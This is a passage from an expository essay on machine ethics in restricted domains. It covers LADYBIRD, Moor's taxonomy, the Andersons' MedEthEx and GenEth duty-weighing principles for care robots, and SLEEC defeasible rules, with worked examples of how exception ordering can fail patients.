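# Teaching machines to make moral decisions in restricted domains: care robots and weapons

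## What a moral decision by a machine is, and what restricting the domain does

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own choices meet moral standards. It differs from the ethics of technology in general, which concerns what people do with machines. The field draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and many of its examples are narrow, such as a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine or a control system that would stop an armed drone from firing on civilians. Such machines act without a person approving each step, and their acts can wrong someone. One common response is to restrict the machine's domain, meaning the setting in which it works. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the field and found 49 papers describing 48 machines, some built and others only specified.

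One of the simplest designs is for a vacuum cleaner. An ordinary robot vacuum sucks up whatever lies in its path, including beetles and spiders. Oliver Bendel's *LADYBIRD* (2017) described one that would spare ladybirds and other beneficial insects. It follows a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an action. The machine first checks whether anything is in its path and, if not, keeps cleaning. If something is there, it checks whether it is an animal and, if so, how big it is. A cat needs no protection because it will not fit into the suction unit. If the animal is a ladybird, the machine stops and, where necessary, informs the owner. Bendel attached numbered comments to the tree's nodes, giving the reasons for each question. Bendel's earlier paper, *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, made moral comments obligatory and also provided for comments on cost and operational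 safety.

People have made most of the relevant choices before this machine stops in front of an insect. The designer chose which animals count and what the machine does when it detects one. The owner chose to buy this model, could have had it modified, and will decide whether to carry the insect outside. The machine has to determine whether the small red object ahead is a ladybird. Bendel proposed using colour sensors, checking for the pattern of spots and then recognising the whole image, because a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted.

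LADYBIRD's designer made most of the moral decisions, but the machine's classification determines whether an animal dies, and nobody reviews it before it takes effect. In this modest sense, a machine makes a moral decision when it chooses among actions, at least one of which could be wrong, based on features that matter under some norm, and no person approves the choice. The machine need not understand the norm or be open to blame.

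### Kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters into them. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor imagined a relief robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to choose whom to help first. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that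 are about something), and the standard example is a normal adult human. Moor thought research should aim for explicit ethical agents.

LADYBIRD is hard to classify in this scheme. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a machine as explicit when its programming or reasoning contains normative premises, and a branch that protects small animals appears to be such a premise. However, the moral reasons are in the annotations, which help developers justify the tree but aren't needed to run the program. Moor's explicit agent adjusts or interprets general principles to fit different situations, and by that standard the vacuum is closer to the cash machine. Tolmeijer and colleagues also object that Moor never defines "agent", which leaves room to dispute whether even an autopilot qualifies.

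Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* together, base their main distinction on what designers can foresee. According to Wallach, in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, a machine can be *operationally* moral to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will meet. They build in the right response, as Bendel does for the insect on the carpet. Once designers can no longer predict how the machine will behave with new inputs, it needs *functional* morality, meaning it must process moral considerations itself when choosing an action. A care robot would need this if a patient refused a pill for a reason nobody had foreseen, and the robot had to weigh the refusal against the risk of a missed dose.

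Wallach also places technologies on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Yale Scientific gives the examples of a hammer, which has neither, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. On this account, the limits of the setting matter as much as the program, since the same program could be operationally adequate in one building and inadequate in the next because its designers foresaw only the first.

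### The parts of a restricted domain

A restricted domain is a setting in which the machine has a limited set of actions, its designers can foresee the situations it will face, the people its actions affect are known, and an authority supplies the norms. The authority might be an owner, a patient, a hospital or a body of law.

How restricted a machine's domain is depends partly on its design. Bendel contrasts simple moral machines, which follow a few rules in standard situations, with complex ones, such as armed drones, which face many morally charged situations. He says a narrow task can turn a complex machine into a simple one. His example is a car whose moral task is braking and does not include ranking human lives. It makes an emergency stop for any human, avoids larger animals, gives rare species special consideration and ignores insects, since braking for every insect could bring it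 to a standstill in the warmer seasons.

A medicine-reminder robot and an armed drone differ on every part of the definition:

| Part | Care robot | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Remind, wait, repeat, notify a nurse or relative | Track, hold fire, refer to an operator, fire |
| Situations | Daily routines in one home or ward, with refusals, missed doses and falls | Changing terrain and moving people, with an opponent who may try to deceive the sensors |
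| People affected | A patient whom the staff know, plus relatives and carers | Strangers, some of them civilians, who have not agreed to anything |
| Authority | Patient, clinicians, care provider and health law, which may disagree | The law of war and a commander's orders |

In some rows, the drone is the more restricted machine. Its list of actions is short, and treaties set out many of its norms. That is one reason engineers thought of Ronald Arkin's *ethical governor*, a component that checks each proposed use of lethal force against encoded rules. It is less clear whose norms the care robot should follow. A doctor may want the patient to take a dose, the patient may want to be left alone, and a daughter may want a phone call whether or not the patient takes it. SLEEC rules, which state social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms together with their exceptions, are one attempt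 to settle such matters beforehand. The drone's difficulty lies mostly in the middle two rows. Its designers cannot list the situations or know the people, and its worst mistake is irreversible.

The most obvious reason designers restrict a domain is to have fewer cases to think through. Bendel thinks a modeller can handle 10 to 20 nodes in a decision tree, and he wants every question in the tree to be answerable from the machine's sensor data.

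Restricting the domain should also make it easier to agree on norms. Bendel rejects the claim that moral machines need a global ethics. In the house and garden, he argues, often only the morality of residents and owners counts, and buyers can choose a machine that suits theirs, much as they choose fair-trade products. This is persuasive for a vacuum cleaner, where the owner's choice affects insects but no other person. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will reach full moral competence but thinks they may work in restricted domains of public morality, where moral sensitivity plays a smaller part. A care robot fits neither Bendel's model of private taste nor Graff's model of shared public rules well, because it works in someone's bedroom, but the buyer may be a hospital and the patient has to live with the result.

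The remaining benefit of a narrow domain is that the machine is easier to test, since testers can cover a good share of the situations. Moor wanted researchers to assess a robot's ethical competence by area, either by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it for justifications. He preferred justifications because people often disagree about ethics. Restricting the domain does not settle which decisions are right, however. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that there is a fact about whether a picture shows a giraffe, whereas the existence of objective moral values is controversial. In practice, a tester measures whether the machine conforms to the authority's norms, so a machine can pass the test and still act badly if those norms are bad.

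Restricting the domain limits what the machine does but not what happens around it. Even Bendel's vacuum may meet a lizard that has escaped from its terrarium, and a care robot designed to handle medicine may be in the room when a visitor collapses or a pan catches fire. The usual safeguard is a default action such as stopping and calling a person, but the machine must first detect that its designers did not cover the situation, and its sensors may miss this. Stopping is also a choice with moral weight, as Tolmeijer and colleagues insist. A care robot that does nothing while its patient lies on the floor has failed more seriously than a vacuum that annoys its owner by stopping too often.

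### Ethical theories and ways of building them in

Once an authority has supplied norms, a programmer has to choose a form for them. Moral philosophy has three main families of theory, and the case of the patient who refuses a pill shows how they differ.

*Consequentialist ethics* judges an act by its outcomes, and the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A consequentialist care robot would predict the results of waiting, repeating the reminder or calling a nurse, score each result for health and distress, and choose the action with the best total. Act utilitarianism applies this test to each act. Rule utilitarianism applies it to general rules, and requires people to follow the best rules even when breaking one would do more good. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that nearly all consequentialist machines use the act version. Their builders have to decide how far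 ahead to look, whose well-being to include and how to measure it. A machine that uses a health measure such as the quality-adjusted life year may choose a different act from one that uses another scale. It may also be wrong simply to add up benefits and harms across people, and the calculation can take too long.

*Duty-based ethics*, or deontology, judges an act by whether it follows moral rules or duties. The care robot would have a duty to respect the patient's refusal and a duty to prevent harm, and in this case the two conflict. Some versions also consider the agent's state of mind. In the survey's example, John tries to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed himself and accidentally tells her the truth. A follower of Kant would still call his act wrong. A programmer can encode a rule against deception, but it is much less clear what would count as a machine's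 motive. Rules are also harder to program than they look, because each exception makes a rule longer, and ranking the rules to settle conflicts assumes that somebody has already found all the relevant rules.

In *virtue ethics*, a good act is one that expresses character traits such as kindness or courage. By this standard, the care robot should do what a kind and sensible nurse would do, which might well be to ask why the patient does not want the pill. Few researchers have tried to build virtue ethics into a machine. A machine probably has no character, and an observer cannot infer a virtue from a series of acts without knowing the reasons behind them. The machine could imitate a virtuous person, but somebody would have to choose the person and find a way to measure the virtue.

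Some philosophers doubt that general principles can settle particular cases at all. Jonathan Dancy argued this in reply to Colin Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011).

Designers who have chosen a moral theory must still decide how to put its content into the machine. In *top-down* design, people state the norms and programmers translate them into code, often as logical rules. LADYBIRD and Arkin's governor are both top-down. The machine's behaviour is comparatively predictable, but the translation can lose or distort something because people seldom state what they know in the detail a program needs.

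In *bottom-up* design, the machine learns from labelled examples or from rewards. A bottom-up LADYBIRD might train on thousands of pictures that owners had marked "spare" or "clean up", without anyone writing a rule about size. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach compared one future version of this approach to the way children learn right and wrong. The machine may learn the wrong rule, or one that fails on cases unlike its training data.

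*Hybrid* design combines the two, for example by fixing a list of duties and learning from examples how much weight to give each one. Bendel's design would not become a hybrid in this sense just by using a learned image recogniser to find ladybirds, because the machine would not have learned any part of the norm. The survey also calls machines hybrid if they mix theories, such as one that follows rules and maximises well-being only when the rules conflict.

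### Why Asimov's laws fail as a specification

The best-known top-down proposal comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots follow three laws. A robot must not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

These laws quickly fail as instructions for an engineer. The clause about inaction has no limit. Moor observes that it might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robot assistant to block its owner's plans because most plans involve some risk. The second law gives no answer when two people issue contradictory orders, a problem Wallach takes from Asimov's stories. The laws also don't define "harm", so the programmer would have to decide whether pressing a pill on an unwilling patient counts as harm, which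 is most of the moral question. If only the missed dose counts, the first law overrides the patient's refusal every time. The laws are no help for an armed drone, because the first law forbids harming people, which is the weapon's purpose.

The laws also don't restrict the domain in any way. They include no list of actions or range of situations, and they require the robot to protect all humans and obey orders from any of them. Confining the robot to one ward would stop it from roaming, but the first law could still override a patient's refusal to take a pill.

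## Duties weighed by a principle learned from experts' cases

Asimov's laws rank a robot's duties in a fixed order. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted machines whose order of duties could change from case to case. They gave each machine several prima facie duties, which hold unless they conflict with a weightier one. The philosopher W. D. Ross, who introduced the idea, relied on intuition to decide which duty was weightier. The Andersons instead had software learn a principle for deciding this from cases on which ethicists agree.

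They applied the method in three systems. MedEthEx advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment. EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to report a refusal. GenEth helps ethicists work out principles for any domain they choose.

### Putting a refusal into numbers

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, which handles a single dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three duties: to avoid harm (nonmaleficence), to do good (beneficence) and to respect the patient's autonomy. All three come from a standard textbook, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The book's fourth principle, justice,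 is not involved in this dilemma.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) sets out the general scheme, which starts with *features*. A feature is anything about an action that matters ethically, such as the harm it causes. Each feature gives rise to a duty to minimise or maximise it. An action is represented by a list of integers, one for each duty, that record how far the action satisfies or violates that duty.

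MedEthEx scores actions on a scale from −2 to +2. For harm, −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means that it will probably prevent severe harm. The scale for benefit works the same way but measures changes in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again to persuade the patient scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is reasonably free of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

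In one case, a patient with a deadly infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting his refusal scores (−2, −2, +2) on the duties concerning harm, benefit and autonomy, while trying again to change his mind scores (+2, +2, −1). The ethicists would accept the refusal, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives (−4, −4, +3), so the right action does much worse on two duties and better on one.

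The developers trained MedEthEx on this case and three others:

| The patient's refusal | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Rejects a drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, after hearing false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Rejects chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
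| Rejects safe surgery for a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each row gave four negative examples, in which the first action is the wrong one.

### Learning the principle

The software learns by *inductive logic programming*, a technique that infers logical rules from examples marked true or false. Here the rule must state when one action is ethically preferable to another. It must cover every example marked true and none marked false, and be no more specific than necessary to do so.

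Anderson and Anderson illustrate the search in *GENETH* with one duty. In the positive example, the first action is preferable. It satisfies the duty and the second action violates it, a difference of +2. Swapping the actions gives a negative example, with a difference of −2. The software starts with the most general rule possible, that the first action is preferable whenever the difference is at least −2. This rule covers both examples, so the software raises the minimum to −1 to exclude the negative one. The new rule still covers a difference of 0, where neither action is preferable. Once the software has that case as a negative example too, it raises the minimum to 1. Because a rule may be wrong about cases the software hasn't seen, they treat its answers on untested cases as provisional.

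When there are several duties, bounds high enough to exclude the negative examples may also exclude a positive one. In that case, the software adds another set of bounds as an alternative, and repeats this until it has covered every positive example.

For MedEthEx, this produced four alternatives. Write ΔH, ΔB and ΔA for the differences between two actions on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The first action is preferable if at least one of these lines is true:

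- ΔA ≥ 3
- ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
- ΔH ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2
- ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2

If a line omits a duty, that duty can have any value. In words, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

There are 18 possible cases, since the harm at stake can be none, some or severe, the benefit likewise, and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues report that the principle from four training cases covered the other 14, but 12 of those follow from the training cases by common sense. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will lead to death, the worker should also accept one with less at stake. The software had to extrapolate in only two cases, both involving a refusal that was not fully autonomous,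 with harm at stake but no benefit. Its answer in both was that the worker should try again.

The correct answers came from the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. MedEthEx therefore shows that a short rule can reproduce one coherent body of judgement about one dilemma. Its finding that harm counts for more than lost benefit, which Ross also believed, has some philosophical interest. Nobody wrote that into the software, although the training cases imply most of it.

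### A reminder decision, hour by hour

MedEthEx asks a health worker about the case, converts the answers into levels and recommends either trying again or accepting. The worker can ignore the recommendation. EthEl itself acts on the principle, deciding whether to give a reminder and whether to notify a carer.

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe running the principle on Nao, a humanoid robot that can find a patient, bring the medicine, talk and email an overseer. The overseer, usually a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the same details for the benefit of taking it. The robot uses these to update the levels as time passes.

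The numbers in this example are invented. A dose is due at 10:00. The doctor enters that a patient who doesn't take it will suffer severe harm after eight hours and lose a small benefit after two hours. Suppose the levels rise in whole steps, so that the harm at stake reaches 1 at 14:00 and 2 at 18:00. Reminding the patient again scores −1 for autonomy, and waiting scores +1. At 10:00 the robot offers the tablet and the patient refuses. The table gives the score for reminding minus the score for waiting.

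| Time | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Waits |
| 12:00 | 0 | +2 | −2 | Waits |
| 14:00 | +2 | +2 | −2 | Reminds again |

At noon, the patient loses the small benefit, but the principle requires a benefit difference of at least 3 to override his wishes. At 14:00, some harm is at stake, and the condition "ΔH ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2" is met. If he refuses again, the robot compares notifying the carer with not notifying. The numbers are the same as before, so it emails the carer. If the tablet offered only a small benefit and missing it did no harm, the robot would leave him alone all day.

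The example assumes that his refusal is not fully autonomous, a judgement that MedEthEx leaves to the health worker. The reminder systems largely leave out this judgement. Under Scientific American's version of the principle, the robot challenges any refusal that would allow harm or a severe loss of welfare. This version assumes a competent adult but doesn't take into account whether the particular decision is fully autonomous. Such a robot would report the religious patient who refuses an antibiotic, although MedEthEx would advise a doctor to accept his decision. One could defend the difference because an email to a nurse is less intrusive than an argument at the bedside, but the nurse must still decide whether to argue.

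### GenEth and cases that contradict each other

The developers of MedEthEx chose its duties and scales before training began. GenEth starts without them and builds them through a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson demonstrated this by rebuilding the principle for medication refusals.

The ethicist first enters a case in which the patient will come to harm without the medicine, so the robot should notify the overseer. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. In the second case, a patient refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the robot should not notify the overseer. Because not notifying is the better action but produces less benefit, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, so the duty must be to maximise benefit. That leaves no reason for the robot not to notify, so GenEth prompts for a missing feature, and the ethicist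 supplies respect for autonomy.

The ethicist then enters a case in which a medicine would remove debilitating symptoms. The robot should notify the overseer, but on the existing scale this case has the same numbers as that of the slightly more comfortable patient, where it should not. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. Later, a patient who would gain only a small benefit doesn't respond when the robot reminds him. The overseer ought to know, but the numbers again match those of a case where the robot should not notify. The ethicist adds a duty to maximise interaction, and GenEth adds the line Δinteraction ≥ 1 to the principle.

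When a robot acts on a principle learned from experts' cases, its developers can find the line of the principle that led to the action and trace it to the cases it came from. For a nurse who wants to know why the robot emailed her, this explanation is more useful than a score.

But GenEth's principles can fail outside their training cases. In another demonstration, Anderson and Anderson used six cases to learn when a car should take control from its driver. One line of the resulting principle makes an action preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and another makes an action preferable if it does better at preventing harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and taking control would pull the car back towards him. Taking control does better at staying in lane and leaving her alone does better at preventing harm, so the principle makes each action preferable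 to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and expect more cases to refine the principle. An ethicist shown this case would surely correct the error, but someone has to think of the case first.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine can think by comparing its answers with a person's. Anderson and Anderson adapted the idea to compare GenEth's principles with the judgements of ethicists, because they considered ordinary human conduct too low a standard.

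Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, whether to reconsider a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on each of the other 11.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the rate falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The lowest individual rate was 75%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, on which the system was bound to give the answer the project had supplied. Outside ethicists' agreement on these is evidence that the training judgements are widely shared. Only the remaining 40% or so, around 11 questions spread over four domains, could test whether the principle generalises.

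The test also leaves out much of what a care robot has to do. The ethicists read short descriptions, whereas a robot must work out from speech and sensor data whether a patient has refused, misheard or fallen asleep. Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might well raise the agreement rate, but it wouldn't improve the principle, and patients don't phrase their refusals with that clarity in mind.

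### Whether the experts agree

The method depends on ethicists agreeing about cases within the domain. The Andersons chose medicine for MedEthEx partly because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed more than those in other applied fields. Yet the most contested questions in the Ethical Turing Test concerned treatment refusals, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. The Andersons reply that people are unlikely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that agreement was clearer in the other three domains.

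Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), who tried the method in both a simulated and a real elder care robot, also reply, more generally, that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. This is plausible for some choices. Two nurses who disagree about how hard a doctor should press a reluctant patient may still agree that a robot shouldn't press him at all.

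The Andersons propose that machines should not make decisions in cases where disagreement remains. This restriction is sensible and stricter than it may look, because it would keep machines out of some settings even if they could outperform the average person there. It is hard to apply inside a running robot, though. Developers train the principle only on cases that ethicists agree about, so it contains no record of which cases are contested and will usually return an answer for those as it would for any other. The Andersons suggest that a future version might attach a probability to each line of the principle, based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. This would help if the robot could also recognise cases unlike any in training.

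When ethicists disagree about whether the reminder robot should tell a carer that a patient has refused his tablet, the robot can't refer the question to the carer without revealing the refusal. Its designers would have to settle the matter beforehand, perhaps by asking the patient, when he moves in, what he wants the staff to know.

Ethicists may also agree on what to do without agreeing on the duties behind it. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to satisfice expected welfare, which means aiming for a good enough outcome. A robot built on that view could notify the nurse in many of the same cases as EthEl. The Andersons' data would not show which theory was right, and the two robots might act differently in an untested case.

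### Whether the list of features is complete

A principle can weigh only the features that somebody has entered. In response to this limitation, the Andersons point to GenEth's contradiction check. If two cases have the same numbers but different right answers, GenEth prompts the ethicist to find what distinguishes them, as it did with the unresponsive patient. The Andersons see it as an advantage that the list of features can grow and that each domain can have its own list.

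The check works well once the right pair of cases is in the system, but it can't reveal a feature that none of the cases brings out. For instance, the principle for medication refusals has no duty of confidentiality. If the overseer in every case is a nurse, no contradiction will arise, and the robot will treat an email to the patient's daughter the same way as one to a nurse. An ethicist would need to enter a case in which the patient had asked the staff not to tell the daughter.

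GenEth compares two actions at a time, both available now. Anderson and Anderson note that one action may still be possible later when the other is not, and that this should affect the choice, but they leave the problem to future work. They treat time and probability as affecting the level of a feature, and so assign them to other parts of the robot. This keeps the principle simple, but those parts must then weigh a small chance of severe harm against a high chance of mild harm, which is itself an ethical question.

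### Whether the levels can be compared

According to the Andersons, the principle never adds the scores for different duties together. It compares each duty's score with a separate bound, which comes from the ethicists' verdicts. This is their answer to the concern that giving both autonomy and preventing harm a score of +2 seems to treat them as equal amounts of something, when it isn't clear what that could be.

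They also argue that fixed weights could not capture those verdicts, and two of the MedEthEx training cases show why. Suppose a machine multiplied the differences in harm, benefit and autonomy by positive weights *h*, *b* and *a*, and chose the action with the higher total. For the machine to accept the religious patient's refusal, 3*a* must be greater than 4*h* + 4*b*. For it to try again with the cancer patient, 2*h* + 2*b* must be greater than 2*a*, so 4*h* + 4*b* must be greater than 4*a*. Then 3*a* would have to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible because *a* is positive.

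The proof is valid, but it depends on the numbers that the developers chose. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. Nobody has measured respect for autonomy, so it is hard to argue that +2 is correct and +8 is not. This arbitrary choice affects the Andersons' method less than it affects a weighted sum, because the software could learn a different bound for the new scale and reach the same verdicts.

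The learned principle still depends on how people assign levels within each duty. A level in MedEthEx combines how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects, so an hour of severe pain and a month of mild discomfort could receive the same number. The steps between levels also matter. In GenEth's principle for medication refusals, a small benefit produces a difference of 2 and a considerable one a difference of 4, and the robot notifies the overseer when the difference is 3 or more. If no harm is at stake and the patient responds, entering "considerable" instead of "small" causes the robot to report the refusal.

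## Rules with exceptions for care robots

The Andersons' software uses scored cases to learn when one duty outweighs another. A group at the University of York has people write the exceptions in words instead, so nobody has to assign a number such as +2 to respect for autonomy. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team can turn a broad principle into SLEEC rules. These rules are *defeasible*, meaning they apply by default but give way when a stated exception holds.

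### From autonomy to a rule about curtains

Their example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. It has cameras, a speaker, voice recognition and a touch screen, and it can open or close the curtains and call a remote support team.

The team first lists the principles that matter in this setting. Townsend and colleagues start from Ross's duties and add principles from medical ethics, law, professional codes and the user's culture, without ranking them. For the dressing robot, the list includes doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and privacy.

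"Respect autonomy" is too vague to program, so the team next picks a *proxy*, a stand-in for the principle that the robot can act on. The two proxies for autonomy are obtaining the user's assent and following the user's instructions. The team then maps each proxy to the robot's capabilities. Voice recognition, for example, lets the robot detect both assent and instructions. The mapping also shows where a capability threatens a principle, such as when the robot uses a camera for a job that a less intrusive infrared sensor could do. A proxy is always narrower than its principle. For example, a user who says yes because the robot has asked four times has assented but has hardly made an autonomous decision.

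The team derives a default rule from this mapping: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. The team then looks for cases in which the default would conflict with another principle. If the user is undressed, opening the curtains violates privacy. The people consulted decide that privacy matters more in this case and add an exception, so the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. This overrides the user's instruction and may upset the user badly, so they add a second exception that has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

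A human carer would probably offer a dressing gown first. The robot can handle clothes, but it won't do this unless someone writes it into the rule. Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions can be complete and that applying a principle always takes judgement. They would stop adding exceptions once new ones no longer increase confidence. They also expect some disagreements to remain after discussion, so the team needs a policy for proceeding without agreement. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers should cancel a robot if they cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities.

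A missing exception can be dangerous. Calinescu and colleagues discuss a home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. When it finds someone on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, but it must not call if the person does not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for the people who need help most. An automated check of the rules can expose this problem. The repaired rule blocks the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. To follow it, the robot needs a new way to check whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting an answer.

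### What "unless" means

A rehabilitation robot provides a longer example. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, write its rules in this form, where each C is a condition and each O an obligation:

- IF C₀ THEN O₀
- UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE O₁
- UNLESS C₂ IN WHICH CASE O₂

A rule can have any number of UNLESS clauses. Its writers can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and can limit when the rule applies, such as to mealtime. They can also delay an obligation or give it a deadline, with a fallback if the robot misses it.

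The logic comes from Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, who read "unless" as "if not". On this reading, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open what happens if she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. The words "in which case" settle that. Each further clause is then an exception to the exception before it, so the form above amounts to three statements:

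- If C₀ is true and C₁ is false, do O₀.
- If C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false, do O₁.
- If C₀, C₁ and C₂ are all true, do O₂.

Later clauses have priority over earlier ones, but a clause applies only if every condition before it is true. For example, when a user asks the robot to open the curtains, it does so if the user is dressed. If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed, unless the user is also highly distressed.

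Calinescu and colleagues give a different priority order, in which the robot follows the last exception in the rule that is true, whether or not the earlier ones are true. For the curtains, the two readings always produce the same action, because a distressed user who is dressed gets open curtains either way, but the readings differ for some other rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes the York group's rule language as accessible to lawyers, ethicists and regulators. That is an advantage over a list of numerical bounds, but a lawyer who can read a rule may still not know which order the software applies.

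### A patient in pain

The robot in De Sanctis and colleagues' study is a humanoid in a rehabilitation centre, where it guides patients with diabetes through exercise and diet programmes. Its camera counts repetitions, and a smartwatch sends it the patient's heart rate, activity and glucose trends. Rule S2 applies during training:

- IF the patient is not exercising, THEN show the next exercise after one minute.
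- UNLESS the patient did too few repetitions, IN WHICH CASE encourage the patient.
- UNLESS the robot has already encouraged the patient, IN WHICH CASE ask on the screen how the patient is and what they would like to do.
- UNLESS the exercises have caused physical problems, IN WHICH CASE tell the patient that the session is suspended, and alert the nurse.

This order works well in an ordinary session. If a patient stops early, the robot encourages them. If that fails, it asks whether they want a longer rest or some water, and it calls the nurse if the exercises have hurt them.

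Now suppose the patient stops early and is in pain, but the robot has not yet encouraged them. The condition in the second UNLESS clause is false, so the robot never reaches the clause about physical problems. It encourages the patient to carry on. If the patient is in pain after finishing all the repetitions, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. Under the other priority order, the same words would bring the nurse in both cases:

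| Patient who has stopped exercising | Order used by De Sanctis and colleagues | Order used by Calinescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Too few repetitions, not yet encouraged, no pain | Encourage | Encourage |
| Too few repetitions, already encouraged, in pain | Suspend and alert the nurse | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| Too few repetitions, not yet encouraged, in pain | Encourage | Suspend and alert the nurse |
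| All repetitions done, in pain | Next exercise after one minute | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| All repetitions done after encouragement, no pain | Next exercise after one minute | Ask on the screen |

Switching to the other order would not simply fix the rule, because a patient who responds to encouragement and finishes the set would get a question instead of the next exercise.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot responds proportionately and tells a temporary loss of motivation from a physical problem before it interrupts the session. The order makes sense if the robot usually learns about pain from the answer on the screen, or if its other evidence is weak, but less sense when it already has good evidence that the exercises have hurt the patient. They also state that the robot's ordinary mission software should handle severe physical problems, outside the SLEEC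 rules. The rules alone therefore don't make the robot safe, and someone has to decide which problems are severe.

The rules would work better with a separate rule that suspends the session and alerts the nurse whenever the exercises cause a physical problem. S2 would then need a condition limiting it to patients without such a problem. Moving the existing clause about physical problems up the list would not help. If it came first, the later exceptions would apply only to patients with a physical problem, and everyone else would see the next exercise however few repetitions they had done.

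The mealtime rule has the same structure. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds them. If they are asleep, it wakes them gently. If they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs the nurse. The last exception is for a risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, when the robot alerts the nurse. Because this exception comes after the one for REM sleep, it covers only patients in REM sleep. If an awake patient is at risk, the robot reminds them to eat, which may be a sensible first step, but it does not alert the nurse.

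### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis and colleagues keep these rules in a separate program that monitors the robot and changes its behaviour when a rule requires it, an approach called *runtime enforcement*. The program repeats four steps, called monitor, analyse, plan and execute.

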